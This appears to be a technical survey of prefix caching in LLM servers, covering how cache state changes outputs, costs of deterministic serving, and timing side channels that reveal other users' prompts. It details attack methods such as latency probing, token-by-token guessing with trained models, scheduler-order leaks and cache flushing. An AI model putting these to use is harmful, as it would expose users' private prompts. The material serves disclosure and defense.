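On a real processor the two routes can group the additions differently. Thinking Machines Lab gives an example in which attention works in blocks of 32 tokens. If 80 tokens are in the cache and 48 are new, a kernel that handles the two groups separately needs three blocks for the first and two for the second. If nothing is in the cache, the same 128 tokens fit in four blocks. For the model's own earlier replies, the server also computed the keys and values one token at a time during decode, but after the cache has emptied it recomputes them in bulk during prefill, often with a different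 kernel.

In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) compared replies with prefix caching switched on and off, using greedy decoding and 200 school mathematics prompts that shared an opening. The text changed on 51.5 percent of prompts for Qwen3-8B, 41.5 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and 30 percent for Mistral-7B. Verma did not isolate the cause within the server. Switching the cache on can also change how the server schedules its work, so reusing the cached prefix may explain only part of these differences.

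*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) closes that gap. Its experiments sent requests strictly one at a time, which rules out any effect of batching, with greedy decoding and a fixed random seed. The main workload was 80 tasks in which a model uses tools over several turns, making about ten requests per task. With prefix reuse off, repeated runs matched in every one of 277,280 tokens and in the probability of each. With reuse on, many tasks took a different course. The rate depended heavily on quantization, which means storing the model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally:

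| Weights stored in | Tool-use tasks that changed, warm against cold | Mathematics answers (of 100) with different text |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 37.4% | 2 |
| 8 bits | 59.5% | 43 |
| 4 bits | 82.5% | 43 |
| 3 bits | 77.1% | 60 |

Near-ties between the two leading tokens were only about 1.2 times as common with 3-bit weights as with 16-bit weights, but the average change that the cache caused in the gap between those tokens was 4.9 times as large. When the researchers converted the 4-bit weights back to 16-bit format, keeping their rounded values but using the ordinary kernels, the share of changed tasks fell from 81.9 to 33.4 percent. So the extra divergence comes mainly from the arithmetic that llama.cpp uses for quantized weights, and another program might behave differently. Quantization is not the root cause, because tasks also changed on vLLM with 16-bit weights, 62.5 percent of them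 for the same Qwen model and 53.8 percent for a Llama model.

When the researchers restored the cache to a known state before each of the 100 mathematics questions, the warm route gave the same text every time, and so did the cold route, but the two routes' texts differed. The prompt and the cache together determined the server's reply, with no randomness, but the customer sees only the prompt.

The server's recent requests also affected the results. llama.cpp keeps a second cache of whole conversations and searches it for the closest match to a new prompt. With this cache at its default setting, 38.8 percent of tasks changed between two consecutive runs of the 4-bit workload. Running other requests in between raised this to 77.5 percent. With the second cache disabled, both figures fell to 1.2 percent. Much the same situation arises when a user returns to a shared machine after a break and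 sends the same prompt, because the server has handled other requests in the meantime.

### Why some papers call caching lossless

Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*. They prove that recomputing keys and values gives exactly the cached numbers, and they report identical output with and without the cache on all six models tested. However, the proof requires a precision that "preserves operation ordering", which serving programs don't guarantee. The test also used only 30 tokens per reply. In *Same Request, Different Answer*, only about 0.6 percent of tokens were close to a tie, so most replies of that length would not contain one.

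Shi, Zheng and Lou (2026) write in *KVShareArena* that exact prefix caching "loses nothing", but they score answers by their overlap with a reference answer, so caching could change a reply's wording without changing its score. In Verma's larger test on five sets of 200 questions, caching changed the text of the replies to 34 to 47 percent of the questions, depending on the model, while average accuracy moved by less than one percentage point. For Llama-3.1-8B, about 2 percent of answers went from right to wrong and about 2.9 percent from wrong to right, and these changes partly cancelled out in the average.

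An earlier OpenAI guide, which survives in a copy titled *Prompt caching*, said that output would be identical with or without caching, because the service stores only the prompt and computes a new response each time. This is a good reason to expect answers of the same quality, but it doesn't guarantee the same wording.

### How long a cache stays warm

Whether the cache expires during a lunch break depends on the provider. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives a default lifetime of five minutes, or an hour at extra cost. The five minutes run from the start of the request, so a reply that takes four minutes to stream leaves the user about one minute to read it and send the next message. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure service, typically clears caches after five to ten minutes of inactivity and always within an hour of last use. An extended option keeps them for up to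 24 hours.

OpenAI originally had the same limits of five to ten idle minutes and one hour, but it now keeps entries for at least 30 minutes. According to its current documentation, writing to the cache costs 1.25 times the normal input price, or 2.5 times with the 12-hour option. After 40 minutes on the default setting, the entry may still be there, depending on what else the machines have had to store.

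### From a lunch break to a different sentence

Researchers have measured each step between a pause and a changed reply, but none of the experiments described here tests all the steps together. Most of the cache misses that Zhu and colleagues recorded came after a person had intervened. *Same Request, Different Answer* and Verma show that a warm and a cold cache can lead to different text. Both studies changed the state of the cache directly, on self-hosted open-source servers, and did not vary the time a user took.

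Putting the links together is reasonable, and I expect the effect to be easy to find in llama.cpp with a quantized model. For a large commercial service it remains an inference, because outsiders don't know which kernels the service uses. A direct test would send the same conversation many times at temperature zero, with pauses of ten seconds in one group and two hours in the other, and check whether replies differ more between the groups than within each. Both groups would have to run at similar times of day, so that effects of server load aren't mistaken for effects of the cache.

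The Claude Code bug is better documented than any of this. Anthropic traced how the idle hour led to the worse reply, but the cause was missing text, not rounding.

### Servers that give the same answer every time

Engineers can remove the numerical effects with batch-invariant kernels, but these slow the system down. Thinking Machines Lab timed 1,000 short replies from an 8-billion-parameter model and found that the kernels, after some tuning, raised the total time from 26 seconds to 42. vLLM and SGLang, another open-source serving program, now offer modes built on the same idea. Gond and colleagues found that turning on SGLang's mode cut its throughput (the tokens it processes per second) by 24 to 36 percent. Zhao and colleagues found losses of up to 74 percent from batch-invariant kernels on larger models.

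When one customer requests a reproducible answer, replies to other customers in the same batch also slow down. In one of Gond and colleagues' tests, eleven ordinary requests together produced 931 tokens a second. When one of the eleven needed a reproducible answer, SGLang had to use the slower kernels for the whole batch, and the total dropped to 415.

Their system, LLM-42, avoids this by checking its output afterward. It generates tokens in the normal fast way, then replays a window of them in a batch of fixed size, where the order of addition is always the same. If the tokens match, the server releases them. Otherwise, it continues from the last token that matched. In the test with eleven requests, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens a second. More than half of requests needed no correction, and even in the worst workload the system recomputed only 11 percent of tokens. The method adds a new timing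 pattern to the stream, because tokens arrive in checked groups and corrections delay them. Where corrections happen depends on the text, so the delays could in principle reveal something about it.

CORUN, a system by Zhao and colleagues, fixes the shape of the batch instead. It prefills each prompt alone and pads every decode step with dummy entries up to the maximum number of users. The server can keep using most fast kernels, because they give a request the same result wherever it sits in a batch of a given size. A decode step for 32 requests took 19.4 milliseconds with standard kernels, 88.4 with batch-invariant ones and 32.6 with CORUN. CORUN guarantees that a request's result does not depend on the other requests in the batch, its position in the batch or the order of arrival, but the guarantee does not mention the state of the cache.

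Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) argue in *Vosti* that piecemeal guarantees of this kind are the underlying problem, and they define determinism for the whole system instead. Under their definition, a server is deterministic if two requests with the same prompt and random seed get bit-for-bit identical scores for every possible token, at every position that both replies reach. This must hold regardless of what other requests and cached data the server had when each request arrived.

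They then tested existing modes against the definition. The table shows how many pairs of score lists matched exactly, first when the batch varied and then when a warm cache replaced a cold one. The vLLM and SGLang rows use the attention kernel that both programs select by default:

| Server and mode | Llama-3.1-8B: batch | Llama-3.1-8B: cache | Gemma-3-4B: batch | Gemma-3-4B: cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
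| vLLM, default | 177 of 296 | 3 of 14 | 70 of 296 | 3 of 14 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | 296 of 296 | 14 of 14 | 193 of 296 | 11 of 14 |
| SGLang, default | 156 of 296 | 4 of 14 | 81 of 296 | 2 of 14 |
| SGLang, deterministic | 296 of 296 | 14 of 14 | 206 of 296 | 10 of 14 |
| Vosti | 296 of 296 | 14 of 14 | 296 of 296 | 14 of 14 |

The special modes passed every test on Llama but failed on the other model, so an operator can't assume that a mode that works on one model will work on another. These tests are much stricter than checking for changed words, because they count a mismatch in the last bits of a score as a failure, and most such mismatches would never reach the user. Vosti uses one fixed set of kernels regardless of what the server is doing, and it has a computer-checked proof that scheduling and caching cannot alter its scores, given certain assumptions about the compiler and the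 hardware. It generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but it was slower than SGLang's deterministic mode and the default modes of both vLLM and SGLang.

Joshi and colleagues argue that a language model defines a range of possible replies, and that insisting on a single one hides the model's uncertainty and its rare dangerous outputs. This is a good argument against judging a model by one greedy reply. It is weaker against the systems above, which can still draw tokens at random and only require that the same draws produce the same text.

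Qin and colleagues' definition also places no limit on how long a reply takes. A server could fully satisfy it and still answer sooner on a cache hit, and a probing client measures that difference in response time.

### Whether one customer can change another's reply

In an ordinary model, a stranger's request can affect another reply in the same batch only by changing the batch's size and shape. Gond and colleagues explain that the server never mixes the numbers of one request into another. An attacker who floods a service might change some replies where the top choices were nearly tied, but couldn't choose which replies to change or in which direction.

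Mixture-of-experts models may be especially sensitive to rounding differences, but the evidence is thin. Each of their layers contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends every token to a few of them. A tiny rounding difference could make the router choose another expert, which would change the calculation far more than the rounding itself. Verma tested this by running the same prompt in five different batch contexts, and repeated the test five times. The ordinary Qwen3-8B always gave one distinct reply. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, gave two, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, another one, gave 3.8 on average. But the ordinary Qwen3-14B also gave two, the models differ in many other ways, and Verma did not record which experts the router chose. An earlier single run had shown a larger contrast, which did not hold up when the test was repeated.

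Requests in the same batch can affect each other more directly if each expert accepts only a limited number of tokens per batch. Once an expert is full, later tokens must go to another expert or skip the step, so the content of one person's request can change how the model processes another's. In *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (2024), Hayes, Shumailov and Yona showed that an attacker could exploit this kind of dependence to change other users' output, in a toy experiment where the malicious and innocent requests shared a batch. The attack would work even with perfect arithmetic, so batch-invariant kernels alone would not prevent it. However, it requires a model whose routing has such limits, and the experiment did not target a running service. Zhao and colleagues tested CORUN on three large mixture-of-experts models, and each gave identical output whatever else was in the batch,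 so interference is not inevitable in this type of model.

### What a changed reply gives away

A reply can depend on the user's pause without revealing how long the pause was. To infer anything about the pause from the reply's wording, an observer has to know what the reply would have been after a different pause.

*Same Request, Different Answer* reports that a 4-bit model gave different text with warm and cold caches on 43 of 100 mathematics questions, and that each route gave the same text every time. An observer who knows the question and has a copy of both possible replies can tell for certain which route the server took in those 43 cases and has to guess in the other 57, so the observer's advantage is 0.43. With 16-bit weights it is 0.02. Even when the replies differ, the observer learns only whether the cache was warm, which is enough to tell a short pause from a long one but not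 whether the user was gone for two hours or ten.

Those figures depend on greedy decoding. Suppose the server instead samples tokens at random, as chat services commonly do, and rounding moves the probability of "eggs" from 0.500 to 0.499 and "butter" from 0.499 to 0.500. Greedy decoding would switch from "eggs" to "butter" every time, but random sampling would produce only one extra "butter" per thousand replies on average, giving an observer who sees that word an advantage of 0.001. Small shifts at many tokens can add up over a long reply, but the randomness of sampling will usually hide them. On a busy server, varying batches add more noise.

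A timestamp in the prompt is different, because the model can write that the user has been away for an hour, and anyone can read that in the reply. The Claude Code bug falls between the two cases. An idle hour made replies forgetful, but the forgetfulness did not reveal the pause. Two other changes were affecting quality in the same weeks, and the combined effect looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic's tests did not reproduce the problems at first, and even with full access to the code, the company took more than a week to find and confirm that idle sessions were the cause.

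## How a shared cache reveals another user's prompt

The arrival time of a reply's first token reveals much more about whether the server had the prompt in its cache than the reply's wording, which reveals little. When several people's requests share a cache, the stored text may be someone else's.

### What an early first token means

In the running example, the server prefills 20,000 tokens a second. Suppose a lawyer asks an assistant about a contract that makes up the first 7,600 tokens of the prompt. Ten minutes later, a probing client with a copy of the contract sends it, followed by 400 different tokens. The server finds the contract in its cache and prefills only the last 400 tokens, so the first token of the response arrives after 0.02 seconds instead of 0.40. The client has never sent the contract before, so somebody else must have sent it recently enough for it still to be in the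 cache.

A client can learn about another user's prompt only if the two share a cache. According to Sun and Xiao, commercial providers now limit sharing to a single account. But one account can cover a whole company, or all the customers of a relay, a firm that forwards many people's requests to a provider.

The wait for the first token also reveals how far a partial match extends. If the client has an older draft that departs from the contract after 3,800 tokens, the server must prefill the remaining 4,200 tokens, and the first token takes 0.21 seconds.

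The timing differences are tiny for short stretches of text. In the example, one more matching block of 16 tokens saves 0.8 milliseconds, or 0.05 milliseconds per token. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a model with 7 billion parameters on an Nvidia A100 processor takes a similar 0.045 milliseconds to compute a token, and less than a hundredth of that to read it from the cache. A client can therefore check fairly easily whether somebody has used a long document that the client already has, but discovering unknown words a few at a time is much harder.

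The same paper tested the easy case in 2024. The researchers built an application that summarized documents using DeepSeek's commercial model and, as such applications usually do, sent every user's requests under one account. The attacker had 200 documents of roughly 12,000 to 24,000 tokens and wanted to know which the victim had uploaded. The attacker sent each document once and counted any wait under two seconds as a hit. Accuracy averaged 89 percent, with false alarms on 5 percent of the documents the victim had not used.

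Confirming that someone submitted a text can reveal private information even when the attacker already has the text. Song and colleagues point out that a law firm that uploads another company's filings may be working on a merger. Even a cache hit on a published system prompt shows that someone was using that application at that time, and Sun and Xiao note that an attacker could use such hits to monitor a person's activity.

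### Finding out unknown text

A probing client can also work out text it has never seen by guessing how a known opening continues. Suppose the unknown part is ten tokens long and each token is one of 100 words. Guessing all ten at once means searching 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, combinations. If each cache hit confirms a single token, the client can guess one token at a time and needs at most 10 × 100 = 1,000 guesses.

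Attackers can use a language model on their own computer to rank the possible next tokens by probability. Trying tokens in that order takes far fewer guesses than trying them at random, and the number of guesses equals the true token's place in the ranking. The first guess is probably right after "I look forward to hearing from", but finding the next token after "My doctor's name is" may take thousands. The number of guesses an attack needs therefore depends less on the length of the text than on how predictable it is.

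Song and colleagues tried this on a chatbot with secret standing instructions. It ran on SGLang version 0.3.0, which matches prefixes down to the single token, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on A100 processors. They took 200 victim prompts from a public collection of over 350,000 synthetic ones and used the rest to train the model that made the guesses. A single measurement recognized 88 percent of one-token hits and gave false alarms on 10 percent of misses. With ten measurements per guess, these figures improved to 99 and 0.3 percent. (If the ten errors had been independent, false alarms would have fallen well below that, so some of the noise must come in runs.)

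The attack needed an average of 5.57 guesses per recovered token. Each guess took 20 requests, ten to time the guess and ten to time a known cache miss for comparison, for a total of about 111 requests per token. This total apparently excludes the requests that the attacker sent to clear the cache.

The reported success rate of 89 percent does not measure how much of each prompt the attack recovered. From the 100 prompts where it worked best, the attack recovered an average of 11.6 tokens, about a short sentence. The longest recovered passage was 81 tokens and took 10,260 requests. The search stopped after 80 wrong guesses at any one position, so a single unusual word could end it. Song and colleagues concluded that the guessing model limited the attack more than the timing did.

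### Blocks and forms

An attacker can guess a prompt one token at a time only if the cache can match one token at a time. vLLM's 16-token blocks match only as a whole, so a guess with 15 correct tokens looks the same as a guess with none. Addagada (2026) calculates in *Governing the KV Cache* that a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens allows about 10⁸³ different blocks. Older versions of vLLM allowed single-token blocks, but the current engine does not.

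Large blocks protect free text much better than forms. If a bank's application always sends "Show transactions for account … in …", the attacker knows everything except the fields. An eight-digit account number leaves 10⁸ possibilities, and fewer if the attacker knows which digits stand for the branch. Checking whether a particular account number is in the cache takes a single request, whatever the block size. The attacker must know everything else in the block, so a field followed directly by the user's own words would be safer. Addagada measured the timing gap on real hardware (149.6 milliseconds for a miss and 32.8 for a hit, with a 2,119-token prefix) but tested the attacks only in simulation.

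In an earlier experiment, *InputSnatch* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2024) attacked a running server that imitated a medical advice service. The service inserts six answers from a form, including age, gender, disease history and symptoms, into a fixed prompt. The researchers ran vLLM 0.6.2 with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and learned typical answers from thousands of real conversations between patients and doctors. The attacker worked out one field at a time and used each answer to narrow down the next, since age and gender make some diseases more likely than others.

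The attack recovered the exact disease entry in 62 percent of cases and the exact symptoms in 13.5 percent. The experiment limited the attacker to five minutes and 5,000 requests a minute, which Addagada describes as realistic. The layout helped the attacker because the application padded the disease and symptom fields to a fixed length, and each field filled several blocks. On 1,600-token prompts, the timing analysis counted the matching blocks correctly 87 percent of the time and was nearly always right about whether a whole field matched.

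### Reading the order instead of the clock

A difference of 0.05 milliseconds is hard to measure over a network, but a scheduler can turn it into a larger one. *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on SGLang, which at the time served the waiting requests with the most cached prompt tokens first by default. The attacker sends several guesses at once, surrounded by filler requests. If one guess matches the victim's prompt for one more token than the others, the scheduler moves it forward and its answer arrives before theirs. The attacker only has to note the order in which the answers arrive.

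The tests ran Llama2-13B on one A100 and used three collections of prompts: fill-in templates, role-playing instructions and short tasks. Each range below covers the results from all three collections.

| What the attacker already knew | Prompts recovered at least in part | Guesses per token | Guesses per recovered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87–100% | 126–212 | 1,502–4,843 |
| The template, but not what the user filled in | 96–100% | 50–132 | 948–3,115 |
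| The user's input and the reply, but not the template | 94–100% | 18–59 | 1,298–4,641 |

These success rates include partial recoveries. When the attacker knew nothing, the attack recovered 56 of the 180 fill-in prompts completely, 102 partly and 22 not at all. The counts leave out the filler requests, and only one victim was using the server.

More than 90 percent of tokens took fewer than ten guesses, but a few rare words raised the averages to dozens or hundreds. For example, if 95 tokens take three guesses each and five take 2,000 each, the average is about 103. In a question about the Frankish Kingdom, the token "Frank" took 4,093 guesses without background knowledge and 24 with it. Names and other specific nouns were generally the hardest to guess, and they are often what an attacker wants. But some secrets are easier to guess because they are short and come from a small range. With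 a known template for calculating body mass index, 60 requests were enough to recover a user's gender, age, weight and height.

### Training a model to guess

A model that knows the victim's field should need fewer guesses. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *OPTILEAK* that training can reduce the number of requests per token by a factor of up to 12.48. They used the same ordering signal on SGLang and trained the guessing model in two stages, starting with ordinary fine-tuning on text from the victim's field. The second stage, which the paper calls reinforcement learning, was direct preference optimization. It concentrated on words the model had ranked low, such as "skin" after "Patient presents", which ranked 478th in the paper's example.

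The results for the smallest guessing model, with 3 billion parameters, show which stage mattered:

| Questions from | Requests per token, untrained | After fine-tuning | After both stages | Prompts recovered within 1,000 requests, untrained and after both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinanceBench (finance) | 240.8 | 20.8 | 19.3 | 2% and 90% |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 42.0 | 26.4 | 21.6 | 37% and 55% |
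| PubMedQA (medical research) | 628.5 | 220.9 | 208.7 | 3% and 31% |

The twelvefold gain comes from only one of the three sets, FinanceBench, where ordinary fine-tuning alone achieves a factor of 11.6. Preference training without fine-tuning hardly helped (238.8 requests on FinanceBench). On the two medical sets, the full method cut requests by factors of 1.9 and 3. The gain was largest on financial questions, probably because their wording is so regular.

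A guessing model trained on the wrong subject did worse than an untrained one. A model trained on finance needed 24 percent more requests on MedQA and 54 percent more on PubMedQA. Larger guessing models were no better than the small one after training, so the attack doesn't need expensive hardware. The attacker does need a good idea of what the victim writes about, which a colleague on the same hospital system would have but a stranger on a general chat service would not.

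### Caches that match by meaning

Some applications put a semantic cache in front of the model. It stores finished answers and returns one whenever a new question is similar enough to an old one. To measure similarity, the cache compares the questions' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning. A hit takes milliseconds because the model doesn't run, while a miss can take several seconds, so the timing difference is much easier to detect than with a KV cache. The attacker also doesn't need the victim's exact words.

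In 2024, Song and colleagues tested GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache. The victim asked, in various wordings, for help planning a meeting about a named person's treatment for a particular illness. The attacker asked similar questions to find out whether, for example, Alice had heart disease. One probe detected 81.4 percent of the victim's matching requests, with an average false alarm rate of 4.5 percent. Five different probes detected 95.4 percent, with an average false alarm rate of 5.6 percent.

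Those averages make the attack look more accurate than it is, because half of the non-matching requests were on unrelated topics. When the victim had asked about Alice with a different illness, five probes gave a false alarm 15.2 percent of the time. A semantic cache therefore reveals that someone asked about Alice's health more reliably than it reveals which illness she has.

Zheng and colleagues attacked a semantic cache for legal questions and recovered the general content of 43 to 100 percent of queries, depending on the area of law.

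### Noise, load and hardware

An attacker can use the time gap between cache hits and misses only if it stands out from the ordinary variation in waiting times. *CacheSolidarity* tested models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and found that the gap grew with the length of the shared prefix and the size of the model. For the smallest model, the gap was negligible because recomputing the prompt took so little time. The gap was also smaller on an H100 processor than on the older A100, again because misses were quicker. As requests arrived faster, queuing came to account for most of the wait, and hits and misses became nearly indistinguishable.

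Abu Bakar (2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, measured the effect of load on a vLLM server that real people were using. The server ran an 8-billion-parameter model on a single small Nvidia machine. Cohen's d, the difference between the average hit and miss times divided by their typical spread, was 0.78 with only the ordinary traffic and fell to 0.21 when two programs sent requests continuously in the background. Adding more programs made no statistically clear difference. The cached request was faster than the uncached one 79 percent of the time without the extra load and 63 percent of the time with two background programs, compared with 50 percent by chance.

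A result from a quiet laboratory server can therefore greatly overstate what an attacker would achieve on a busy one. But load doesn't remove all of the signal. If the errors were independent, a majority vote over nine such pairs would raise accuracy from 63 percent to about 80 percent. How much signal is lost also varies with the setup. On two linked machines, d fell from 3.4 to 0.5, and two trials with SGLang were inconclusive.

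Load also pushes the victim's text out of memory. According to *PrefixBench-H100* (2026), vLLM discards the blocks that have gone unused the longest. In Wu and colleagues' tests, which relied on order rather than duration, the recovered text stayed about the same length with up to 200 simulated users and became much shorter beyond that. Each user sent only 40 requests every three hours, so 200 users sent fewer than one request a second in total. That is very little traffic, though all of it went to a single processor. Newer models store less data per token, which gives the attacker more time. With one such Llama3 model, the attack recovered all 153 role-playing prompts in full, although it needed more than twice as many guesses per token as with Llama2-13B.

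A large service has many machines, and the probe has to reach the one that holds the victim's text. Wu and colleagues left this problem open. Gateways that send each request to the machine with the best cache match would solve it for the attacker.

The attack fails when prompts differ at the very start, because a prefix cache reuses only text that matches from the beginning. *Agent-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks on Non-Prefix KV Cache in RAG* (2026) demonstrates this for systems that look up documents and add them to the prompt. When each user's prompt had its own opening, right and wrong guesses about the document took equally long to process. However, some newer serving programs can reuse a stored document wherever it appears in the prompt, which would remove this protection.

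### Probes that change the cache

Probing the cache changes it, because the server stores the probe's keys and values as it would for any other prompt. If the client sends the same guess again, the guess will hit the cache whether or not the victim ever wrote it. Sun and Xiao conclude that only the first probe of a given prefix is informative until the server discards the entry, and that sending several copies at almost the same moment does not avoid this limit.

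The server caches the client's own guesses, which matters more for repeating a guess than for making a new one. Suppose the client has established that a prompt begins "Imagine you are" and wrongly guesses that "a" comes next. The server now holds "Imagine you are a", but that does not affect a test of "Imagine you are an" if the server matches single tokens. The client can keep going as long as each guess is new and one measurement per guess is enough. If noise makes ten measurements necessary, the client has to clear the earlier probe from the cache before each repeat.

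Song and colleagues cleared the cache by flooding the server with unrelated requests. On their SGLang server, this took 15 requests of about 200 tokens and about five seconds, while clearing the semantic cache took 1,000 requests. Flooding also removes the victim's text. When they were trying to recover the chatbot's standing instructions, they could send the chatbot any message to make it send those instructions again. But a question that a person asks only once would be gone. Repeated measurement therefore works much better against text that an application sends repeatedly than against private messages.

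*HijackKV* (2026), which studies a different attack on shared caches, notes that a probe can also refresh an entry or push another one out. Refreshing can help the attacker because a hit marks the matched part of the victim's text as recently used, which keeps it in memory longer. Wu and colleagues used their own wrong guesses to tell when to give up on a prompt. They sent these guesses after the victim's prompt, so once the server had discarded one of them, it had probably discarded the victim's prompt too.

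### What the attacker learns

A successful attack on a KV cache reveals some or all of a prompt and roughly when someone used it. It identifies the user only if the prompt includes a name or account number, or if the attacker knows that just one person uses the prompt's template.

*CacheSolidarity* ran an automatic detector over three collections of chat logs and found personal details in 19 to 27 percent of prompts. When those details were hidden, a small language model could fill them in for 23 to 53 percent of these prompts. These figures probably overstate the danger, because the detector looks for names, places and dates in general, and one of the paper's examples of a sensitive prompt is about Barack Obama's visit to Berlin. A famous name is also much easier to guess than a private one.

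A client that probes the KV cache receives a newly generated reply, not the victim's. The attacker can start guessing the victim's reply once the victim sends another message, because the application then includes the earlier reply in the prompt. This may be possible even sooner on vLLM because, according to Wu and colleagues, it also keeps the keys and values it computes during decode. In both cases, the attacker must first guess the entire prompt correctly. With a semantic cache, the attacker only needs to ask a similar question to receive the stored answer generated for another user.

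## What tests of commercial services have found

Researchers ran most of the attacks in the previous section on servers they had set up themselves. On commercial services, the risk depends on who shares a cache. In 2024, services often shared a cache among all their customers. By late 2025, the providers that researchers retested shared caches only within an account, but relays were putting strangers into the same account.

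### The 2024 audit

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 providers in September and early October 2024. A few had announced that they cached prompts, and others might have been doing it without telling anyone.

To produce a cache miss, the researchers sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters separated by spaces, so that each letter made one token. To try for a hit, they sent such a prompt from one of their own accounts, the "victim", and then used another, the "attacker", to send a prompt with the same first 4,750 letters but a different ending. Two random prompts would share even their first 15 letters less than once in 10²⁵ tries, so any hit had to come from the victim's request. Each request asked for only one token of output, so the total response time equaled the time to first token.

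They collected 250 times from each procedure, in random order, and compared them with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For every possible cut-off t, the test takes the share of times below t in the hit procedure and subtracts the share below t in the miss procedure. The test statistic D is the largest difference:

D = max over t of [F_hit(t) − F_miss(t)]

D is also the advantage of an observer who picks the best cut-off for these measurements. On a service without caching, the two procedures are equivalent, so D should be small. The p-value is the chance of getting a D at least this large on such a service. With 250 response times from each procedure, it is roughly exp(−250 × D²). If 150 of the 250 hit times fall below some cut-off but only 75 of the miss times do, D is at least 0.3 and the p-value is at most about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

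Gu and colleagues reported caching only when the p-value was below 10⁻⁸, and they used a stricter limit when they ran several versions of a test. A D below about 0.27 therefore counted as no detection. This made false alarms extremely unlikely, but it also meant that the tests missed some real caching, such as DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's replies included the number of tokens that came from the cache, which confirmed the hits, but the hits were no faster than the misses.

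The audit first looked for caching within one account, then between users in the same organization (where the service had organizations), and finally between unrelated customers. It found caching at 8 of the 17 providers. At 7 of them, one customer's request could speed up an unrelated customer's:

| Provider | Model | Victim requests needed | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0.90 |
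| Replicate | Llama 3 8B | 1 | 1.00 |
| Fireworks | Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0.77 |
| Deep Infra | Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.84 |
| Lepton | Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.71 |
| Azure | text-embedding-3-small | 25 | 0.80 |
| OpenAI | text-embedding-3-small | 25 | 0.78 |

Average precision measures how well the times separate the two procedures, from about 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. Replicate's figure comes from processing times the service reported, so network noise did not affect it. On some services, the victim may have had to repeat the prompt because requests went to random machines, each with its own cache.

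Anthropic, the eighth provider, shared caches only within an organization, as its documentation stated. OpenAI did the same for its chat model GPT-4o mini but shared its embedding model's caches among all users, so a company's policy could differ between products.

The signal was strong for prompts of 1,000 tokens or more but weakened as the prompt or the shared part got shorter, eventually disappearing. So in 2024, a stranger could in principle have checked whether somebody had recently sent a particular long document to one of these services. The researchers could not recover unknown text token by token, however, because they could not reliably detect one extra matching token.

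### What the timings revealed about a model

The audit's timings revealed part of the unpublished design of text-embedding-3-small, an OpenAI model that produces the kind of embeddings that semantic caches compare.

Prefix caching works in a decoder-only transformer, the design of nearly all chat models, because each token draws only on the tokens before it. Many embedding models instead use an encoder, in which every token draws on every other token. Changing the last word then changes the keys and values throughout, so prefix caching cannot work. Because text-embedding-3-small responded faster when a prompt shared only its opening with an earlier one, Gu and colleagues concluded that the model was decoder-only, assuming it was a transformer. They also checked that a new ending changed the returned embedding, which rules out the service having reused a stored answer to a similar prompt.

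These measurements are also direct evidence that a cache hit can change what a commercial model computes. In one series of 25 identical requests for an embedding, six responses took less than 0.04 seconds and the others took at least 0.076. The embeddings in the six fast responses agreed with one another but differed slightly from the usual embedding in the slow ones, typically by between 0.00001 and 0.0001 in each number. Gu and colleagues suspect that the service stored keys and values at a lower precision than it used to compute them. The difference did little harm here because an embedding model does not choose a next token, which a small numerical change could alter.

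### What changed after the audit

In October 2024 Gu and colleagues reported their results to each provider where they had found caching, and gave them at least 60 days before publication. At least five made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organizations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability in its embedding service before the paper came out.

The table above therefore shows results from 2024, not which services are safe now. Even the audit's largest test on a chat model cost only between $1.69 and $8.44, so providers could easily have afforded to check for themselves.

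### The same leak through a relay

OpenRouter, a large relay, gives its customers access to many companies' models. By default, it forwards their requests under its own credentials, so all of that traffic appears to the provider to come from one organization.

Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, tested one model each from OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks between November 12 and December 8, 2025. The method was close to that of the 2024 audit. Each test used 250 pairs of cache hits and misses, the same threshold as the audit, and prompts of 4,096 random letters that shared their first 95 percent. Fahey alternated hits and misses so that changes in server load would affect both equally. Fahey timed the replies and also read the count of cached tokens that some providers include in each reply.

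The table gives the results for pairs of different customers. In the last column, the requests still went through OpenRouter, but each customer supplied their own key to the provider:

| Provider | Directly | Through OpenRouter | Through OpenRouter, own keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | p = 0.0083, no cached tokens | p = 0.0017, cached tokens in 100% | p = 0.69, no cached tokens |
| Fireworks | p = 0.61, no cached tokens | p = 4 × 10⁻¹⁵, no count | p = 0.61, no cached tokens |
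| OpenAI | p = 0.69, no cached tokens | p = 0.61, cached tokens in 4.8% | p = 0.16, no cached tokens |

All three providers kept direct customers' caches separate, but OpenRouter's customers could reuse each other's cached prompts with all three. The reuse stopped when customers used their own keys, which suggests that the shared credentials caused it.

Timing alone revealed the reuse only on Fireworks, where the p-value corresponds to a D of about 0.36. On Groq, D was about 0.17, too small to pass the threshold, and the evidence came from the token counts. Timing did not reveal reuse on OpenAI, and only 4.8 percent of its replies, or about 12 in 250, reported cached tokens. This was far below the more than half that Fahey's rule required for a detection by token count. But the prompts were random, so a single hit on another customer's text is enough to show that the caches were not fully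 separate. Where a provider reports the token count, an attacker has little reason to measure response times, because the count gives the length of the match and isn't affected by network noise.

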